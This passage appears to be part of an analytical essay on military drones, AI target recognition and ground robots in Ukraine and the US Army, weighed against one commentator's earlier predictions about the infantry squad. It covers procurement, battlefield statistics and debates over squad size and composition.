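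Onboard target recognition removes the need for a link in the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal fades. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that drones with such AI often needed only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). Eight or nine is higher than the 2.5 to 5 above, probably because she counted drones per completed task and not per arrival. Once the link is gone, however, nobody can call off the attack if the pilot chose the wrong target.

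### What AI decides

AI therefore mainly sorts reports and images to help find targets, and steers some drones through the final approach. Between those steps, people generally decide whether a target is worth attacking, which weapon to use and whether to launch. Scales wanted AI to help with these choices by giving a sergeant the tools to make a colonel's decisions. So far, sergeants have gained authority mostly from having their own drones, and less from computer-generated advice.

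US Army planners expect such advice in a few years, and at a higher level. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and Major General Jake Kwon imagine an infantry company in 2028 using algorithms that analyze the terrain and suggest places to trap the enemy. The company commander and platoon leaders choose among these suggestions and give the orders. Jensen and Kwon want soldiers to learn how such systems reach their recommendations, because leaders must be able to question the software to make the decisions themselves.

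### Sights, headsets and software in the US Army

American infantry have received a rifle sight with some of the features Scales described. The XM157, which the Army ordered from Vortex Optics in January 2022, measures the distance to a target, calculates the bullet's path and shows the soldier where to aim. The contract allows for up to 250,000 sights over ten years, and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division received the first ones with their new rifles in March 2024. The sight does not steady the rifle or control when it fires, so it cannot guarantee a kill with each shot. In Pentagon tests, soldiers rated it poorly for ease of use. In May 2025 the Army also bought a smaller number of SMASH sights, mainly for shooting down small drones. These track a target and release the shot only when the aim is right.

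The squad's headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), has gone worse. Army Times listed it among the early priorities of the task force Scales advised. It was meant to combine night vision, navigation and targeting in one display and share data across the squad. In March 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion, but soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain. The defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025. That September, six years after Scales's talk, the Army paid Anduril and a smaller firm, Rivet, to develop prototypes for a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. The Army had committed to producing IVAS before the device worked, which is what Scales had called early lock.

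Many American infantry leaders already wear a phone on their chest that runs map software called ATAK, but they lack Scales's single icon. *Distributed Combat Power* explains that companies and battalions control the mortars, brigades control the artillery, and a small unit usually has to ask specialists for fire. The Army trains sergeants to make the request, but often reserves the larger exercises in coordinating fire for officers. Its main new command software is also going to divisions and corps first.

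### The order for drones in every squad

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to equip every squad with small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026 (30 September 2026), Breaking Defense (2025) reported. DefenseScoop gave the deadline as the end of 2026 and added that units in the Indo-Pacific would come first. Three months later a leader of the 25th Infantry Division, which is based in Hawaii and so falls within that priority region, ruled out drones for squads and teams. Seck (2025) reported that the Army was finding a limit to how many drones a unit could handle.

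The Pentagon then set out to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. It tests competing models in trials called Gauntlets and orders from the winners. After the first trial, which ended in March 2026, it ordered 22,320 drones, all due within four and a half months. By 25 August it had received 13,440, or 60 percent, and only three of the 11 companies had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 30,000 ordered, with 60,000 more to follow from the second trial.

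Public reporting gives no count of equipped squads, but the Army almost certainly missed the September deadline. Less than two weeks before it, Army leaders still described drones for squads as a goal, according to Sampson (2026) in *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones to every squad*. In mid-October Hegseth was seeking another $50 billion to raise the Pentagon's stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Equipping the squads by the end of December looks little more realistic. The military can move drones in bulk when a regional command wants them. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports more than 25,000 deliveries to the Middle East command this year, but that total includes defences against drones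 and does not show how many went to squads.

A rough calculation shows that one drone per squad would make little difference. A standard infantry brigade has 81 rifle squads, and the Army has about 60 combat brigades, including the National Guard, so it has at most about 5,000 such squads. If the Army had received all 13,440 drones and sent them straight to those squads, each would have had two or three. At the failure rates in Ukraine, about one drone per squad would have reached its target, with none left for training.

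### Hedgehog 2025

The Hedgehog 2025 exercise gives some idea of how NATO troops would fare against an enemy who already fights this way. It was held in Estonia that May and involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. About ten Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy. *Distributed Combat Power* reports that they put two NATO battalions, including American troops, out of action.

This exercise comes closest to demonstrating Scales's central claim, because a team about the size of a squad did the work of a far larger force. But the ten were experienced specialists with no ground to hold, no supplies to protect and no real enemy hunting them. The result also depends on how much the defenders could jam and how the umpires scored hits, and the article explains neither. Drones that fail more than half the time against Russian jammers would look much more effective if umpires counted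 most attacks as successful. The exercise is stronger evidence that the battalions were unready for drones than that an ordinary squad could have beaten them.

The earlier result may not have been a fluke. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (September 2026) that American units also reportedly did badly against Ukrainian drone units in Germany in 2026.

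### Was bureaucracy the obstacle?

Hegseth agreed with Scales's diagnosis. He blamed "red tape" for the shortage of drones, and his order, quoted by EurAsian Times, told senior officers to overcome "the bureaucracy's instinctive risk-aversion". The Army's handling of its experimental drone battalion in Europe offers some support for this view. The 600-strong unit was supposed to learn from Ukraine. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* reported that the Army decided to end its drone mission after less than a year, amid tension between the officers who had conceived it and the acting chief of staff. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with 'deep concerns' press Army leadership* (2026) reported that four members of Congress wrote to the Army's leaders to question the decision. The Army replied that the unit was always temporary and that drones belong at every level, and the second point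 is close to what Scales wanted.

Other obstacles were physical. Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, not on a lack of money or effort. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, and Scales's quadcopter from Walmart probably came from the same supply chain. American law forbids the Pentagon to use these components. The ban could be called bureaucratic, but Congress had security reasons for it, and lifting it would leave the Army dependent on a likely enemy.

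The drones were not ready either. In the first Gauntlet, seven years after Scales said the technology existed, only 24 percent of the drones flew ten kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. This quick progress came from better engineering and a large customer rather than from less paperwork.

Searle cites complaints that Ukrainian officials also slowed both buying and doctrine, but volunteers and charities worked around them. One campaign raised more than $108 million for drones and training, and the number of Ukrainian drone makers rose from seven to 80 in a year. The phones and maps existed in 2019 and American sergeants still have to ask specialists for fire, so Scales was right that organisation was holding back the app. But he was wrong about the strike itself, which needed drones that could survive jamming and an industry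 able to replace them by the thousand.

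## Ground robots and the make-up of the squad

Drones, batteries and jammers let a squad strike further, but they add to a load that Scales already thought was too heavy. In March 2019 he wrote that an infantryman carried about 60 pounds in the Second World War and now carried over 100, mostly because of body armour. He thought that nobody could fight well on foot while carrying more than about a third of his body weight, and that the only practical solution was to put the excess on a robot.

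By that rule a 180-pound soldier should carry 60 pounds, so a robot has to take at least 40 pounds from each soldier, or 360 pounds for an Army squad of nine. But soldiers need their armour, weapons and ammunition in a fight, so only the pack can go on the robot. When an Army team weighed infantry equipment in Afghanistan in 2003, the gear soldiers fought in averaged about 63 pounds, and a marching pack brought the total to about 101. The robot can therefore bring the load down to about the 60 pounds in Scales's calculation only if it takes the whole pack, and it has to stay close enough for soldiers to get at their gear.

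### The Army's robotic mule

The Army chose an eight-wheeled, radio-controlled carrier called the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET). Two infantry brigades tested 80 machines from four makers for six months. According to the U.S. Army, the trial confirmed that the machines could carry at least 1,000 pounds and cover more than 60 miles in three days. That weight is nearly three times the load that Scales's rule requires.

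The Army then ordered 624 carriers for $162.4 million, about $260,000 each, and planned to start deliveries in early 2021, as it announced in *Robotic 'mules' set to modernize infantry brigade combat teams*. General Dynamics delivered the first 16 in November 2022, more than a year and a half late, according to Army Recognition's *General Dynamics delivers to US Army 16 S-MET* (2022). At one carrier per squad, the order would equip fewer than eight infantry brigades. The Army eventually wants 2,819 carriers, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal budget and contract data.

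Most of the remainder will probably be a second version with twice the payload. The Army plans to award the production contract in late fiscal 2027, possibly for more than 2,000 machines, according to Defense Daily's *Rheinmetall, HDT To Build Prototypes For Next Version Of Army's Cargo-Carrying Robots*. To prepare for the second version, Army Reserve researchers contacted every unit that had the first, interviewing the heavy users and surveying the "limited-use" units (An 2026, *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule*). The separate survey suggests that some units hardly used the machine.

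Scales wanted something "lighter, more mobile and handy" that could stay with a small unit for days. The S-MET has run for three days in trials, but it is not especially light or handy, and the full order of 624 would be enough for only about one American squad in eight. The Army has also eased soldiers' loads with the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light crewed truck that carries nine soldiers and their equipment. In a war like Ukraine's, the squad would have to leave the truck several miles short of the front and walk.

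Armed robots have done worse. Future Combat Systems failed to produce one. Its successor, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, was meant to scout and fight ahead of crewed armour, but the Army cancelled its development in 2025, as two senior defence officials confirmed in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development*.

The Army's newest effort is closer to what Ukraine does. In August 2026 it chose six companies to build robots that carry supplies over the last stretch to the front and bring casualties back. Each company will deliver four prototypes, and an Army unit will test them in early 2027 before any decision on production, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026). In December the Army was also preparing to test supply robots for the Arctic at a camp in Minnesota, Peck (2026) reported in *US Army to test robots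 for hauling supplies in the Arctic*.

### Supply and rescue in Ukraine

Scales also imagined robots that would travel to the squad rather than march with it. His cone of impunity included evacuation and "retail resupply from unmanned aerial and ground robotic vehicles". This part of his vision has come true on a large scale in Ukraine.

Ukrainian ground robots completed 2,931 missions in November 2025 and 5,251 in December, according to *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). The defence ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) shows the total rising each month, from 7,511 in January to 7,960 in February, 9,072 in March, 11,028 in April, 14,059 in May, 16,664 in June, 19,940 in July and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports a record 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day.

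Some of this growth may come from better reporting, because units earn points for the missions they log. The number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. If those months were roughly January to May, each unit logged about 60 missions a month throughout, and the total grew because more units took part. Better reporting alone probably doesn't explain the later growth, which is too steep.

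Most of these missions are deliveries. Trucks can bring supplies only part of the way, so soldiers used to transfer them to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Robots now handle the last and most dangerous stages. They typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms (440 to 660 pounds), according to ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026), so even a small one could take the 360 pounds that Scales's squad has to shed.

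Bidochko (2026) found in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading users, are supply or evacuation. Another 2 percent are combat, and the rest include laying mines. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Soldiers carrying 60-pound loads would need about 11,000 trips a month to move 300 tons. Vehicles would once have carried some of it, but the robots still save a lot of labour for an army short of men.

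Small Wars Journal says ground robots carry roughly 80 percent of front-line supplies, which is probably too high for the army as a whole. Figures of 70 to 90 percent come from individual units that use robots heavily. Bidochko reports that large aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. These drones can fly over mines and mud, but unlike ground robots, they cannot bring back the wounded.

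Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, described evacuation by robot as routine in January 2026, but by his account it was still "sporadic" in mid-2025. It can be very slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from beyond a heavily mined route, travelling about 12 kilometres each way. An FPV drone hit the robot, but the soldier survived. Many people with severe internal bleeding would not survive a trip that long. Another soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue him before a seventh brought him out.

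### Losses and cheap machines

Bidochko lists mines, FPV drones, small-arms fire, lost communications and difficult ground as frequent causes of robot losses. Batteries limit the robots' range, and Small Wars Journal adds that driving one is harder to learn than it looks.

Nobody has published a reliable loss rate, but Ukraine's order and mission counts allow a rough estimate. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026), and logged about 86,000 missions in that time. If it had lost as many robots as it ordered, each would have lasted about four missions. The real average is probably higher, because many of those robots had not yet arrived and others were still working. One unit used a single Termit, a common supply robot, for 18 trips in a month, according to the Lowy Institute.

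Russia also loses many ground robots, but the figures conflict. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine claimed hits on more than 4,000 in 2026, while its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. The larger number may include robots that survived or that Ukrainian drones hit more than once.

Ukraine can accept such losses because a ground robot costs between $10,000 and $30,000, by Small Wars Journal's figures. The US Marines and the Army's Rangers are spending nearly $25 million on just over a dozen robots from Overland AI, which could mean close to $2 million each if the price covers little else. An army is unlikely to send seven robots after one man at that price. Part of the difference pays for autonomy. Ukrainian crews usually steer their robots remotely, while Overland wants its vehicles to keep going when communications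 fail. That would remove one common cause of loss, but the robots would still be vulnerable to mines and FPV drones.

### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. Bidochko calls it Ukraine's first fully robotised operation with ground drones. The evidence comes mainly from the brigade, and it is unclear who held the ground afterwards. Khartiia nevertheless says supply is the most important job for its robots.

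The 3rd Assault Brigade went further in the same region in July 2025. Retired General James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Lieutenant Colonel Maggie Harris retold the episode for the Modern War Institute. Explosive drones struck a fortified Russian position, and a robot carrying a charge blew its way in. When another robot approached, the defenders surrendered. Mingus and Harris think that an enemy that cannot feel fear or fatigue demoralises soldiers. That may be right, but the defenders had a simpler reason to surrender, because their bunker was wrecked and a second bomb was approaching. Mingus and Harris do not say who occupied the position after the surrender.

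President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only uncrewed systems. The announcement is weak evidence on its own, and again it is unclear who held the position afterwards. Five months later Fedorov, by then out of office, launched a project called the Army of Robots. One of its goals was to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). This would be a strange goal if Ukraine had already fully achieved it. Fedorov may have meant that robots would hold the position after taking it, or that they would take one whose defenders did not surrender.

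The largest known attempt failed. In early November 2026, Russian sources reported that 28 armed ground robots had attacked near Lyman, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed with explosives (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian sources have an interest in reporting a Ukrainian defeat, but Axe (2026), writing for a Ukrainian outlet in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concluded that Russian drones defeated the robots. He thinks the defeat will hardly matter, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might get through. They might, but drones that can stop infantry and tanks on open ground can also stop slow robots.

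Robots may be better suited to defence. In 2025 one with a heavy machine gun guarded an important crossroads against repeated Russian attacks. It was probably the robot that held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute. This is the clearest case of a robot holding ground that would otherwise have needed infantry. But somebody had to recharge and reload it, and it could not search a cellar, dig a trench or guard prisoners.

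### Replacement or help

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, makes the strongest claim for replacement. He argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. Bidochko sees the robots mainly as a way to save labour, since so few of them fight. The co-founder of Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, also said in July 2026 that only "a very small number" were in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*), although he expected combat to be their future.

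These positions conflict less than they seem to. If robots fetch the water and batteries, an infantry company needs fewer soldiers, even if no robot fires a shot. A cut of 30 percent is therefore conceivable in a unit with many robots. A cut of 80 percent is harder to support, because robots would then have to hold most of the trenches themselves, and the evidence that they could is so far limited to a few successful operations and one machine gun at a crossroads.

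Scales mostly saw robots as help for the infantry. He wanted them to carry loads, scout and do especially dangerous jobs so that fewer infantrymen would die, but he kept the infantry at the centre of the fight. Ukraine's experience supports this view.

### A larger and more varied squad

Scales thought the extra work might require a larger squad, with members skilled in communications, specialised weapons, medicine, intelligence and uncrewed vehicles. Adding one of each would increase an Army squad from nine soldiers to 14. If the squad stayed at nine, it would have a leader, two team leaders, five specialists and one ordinary rifleman, unless some soldiers filled two roles. With about 5,000 squads, the Army would need 25,000 specialists.

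Scales probably took special operations as his model, calling them the best laboratory for small-unit tactics. An Army Special Forces team has 12 members, including the captain who leads it, medics, communications sergeants and weapons experts. But the Army selects these soldiers carefully and trains them for a year or more, which it could hardly do for every infantry squad.

The Marine Corps tried a modest version of Scales's idea in 2018, when its commandant, General Robert Neller, announced a squad of 12 that included a "systems operator" to handle drones and other electronics. After several years of trials the Marines settled on 13, the size they had started with. The Army has kept its squad at nine, usually led by a staff sergeant. Neither service has adopted the larger squad Scales suggested.

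His advice about preparation has done better. In 2010 he wanted the military to select, train, bond and pay small units roughly as professional sports teams do. Starting in 2018, the Army lengthened initial infantry training from 14 weeks to 22, which gives recruits more practice but doesn't change who is recruited. But an American infantryman still receives the same basic pay as a clerk of equal rank and length of service, and the early retirement that Scales proposed for worn-out infantry does not exist.

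Ukraine has tested higher pay under much harsher conditions. It has offered combat bonuses of up to 100,000 hryvnias a month, several times what soldiers in the rear earn, and still cannot find enough infantry. The shortage might be worse without the money, so this does not prove that higher pay is useless. But Scales was thinking of a volunteer army in which few infantrymen die, and money is less persuasive to recruits who expect to spend months in a foxhole with drones overhead.

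The US Army tried keeping units together in the 1980s. Its COHORT programme kept soldiers in the same company from training through a three-year tour, but the Army later went back to replacing people one at a time. Even in peacetime, promotions, schools and injuries make it hard to keep a unit together. Ukrainian infantry often stay together for long periods, but without the rest and training Scales had in mind, and casualties keep breaking up the groups.

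### Who should fly the drones

Ukraine has put much of its drone expertise into specialist units. It created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and almost every brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots, according to Farrell. Scales expected a squad to have its own robot and a member who could operate it. In Ukraine the robot usually belongs to another unit, which sends it forward with supplies and brings it back.

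The equipment explains much of this, since a reconnaissance drone team has far more than a squad on foot can carry. Specialists also get more practice, which matters when so many FPV drones fail. A single headquarters can keep friendly crews from jamming one another. A pilot wearing goggles cannot watch the ground around him, so he usually needs another soldier to guard him. That takes two people out of the firefight, leaving seven in a squad of nine but at most one in a Ukrainian position of two or three.

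But a squad that has to ask another unit for every drone may wait too long for it. Some Ukrainian squads therefore also fly small drones of their own, and a similar mix seems most sensible for the US Army. A squad could train two members to fly a simple drone, so that it still has a pilot if one becomes a casualty, while companies and battalions run the heavier drones and the ground robots. The medic is a better candidate for a permanent place in the squad than the drone pilot, because a medic must be beside a wounded soldier to stop the bleeding, while a pilot can work from several kilometres away.

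Specialist units recruit from the same limited pool as the infantry. A good drone crew can kill more Russians than a rifle squad and is less likely to die doing it, so Ukraine has strong reasons to send capable recruits to drone units. But those recruits are then missing from the trenches when bad weather grounds the drones.
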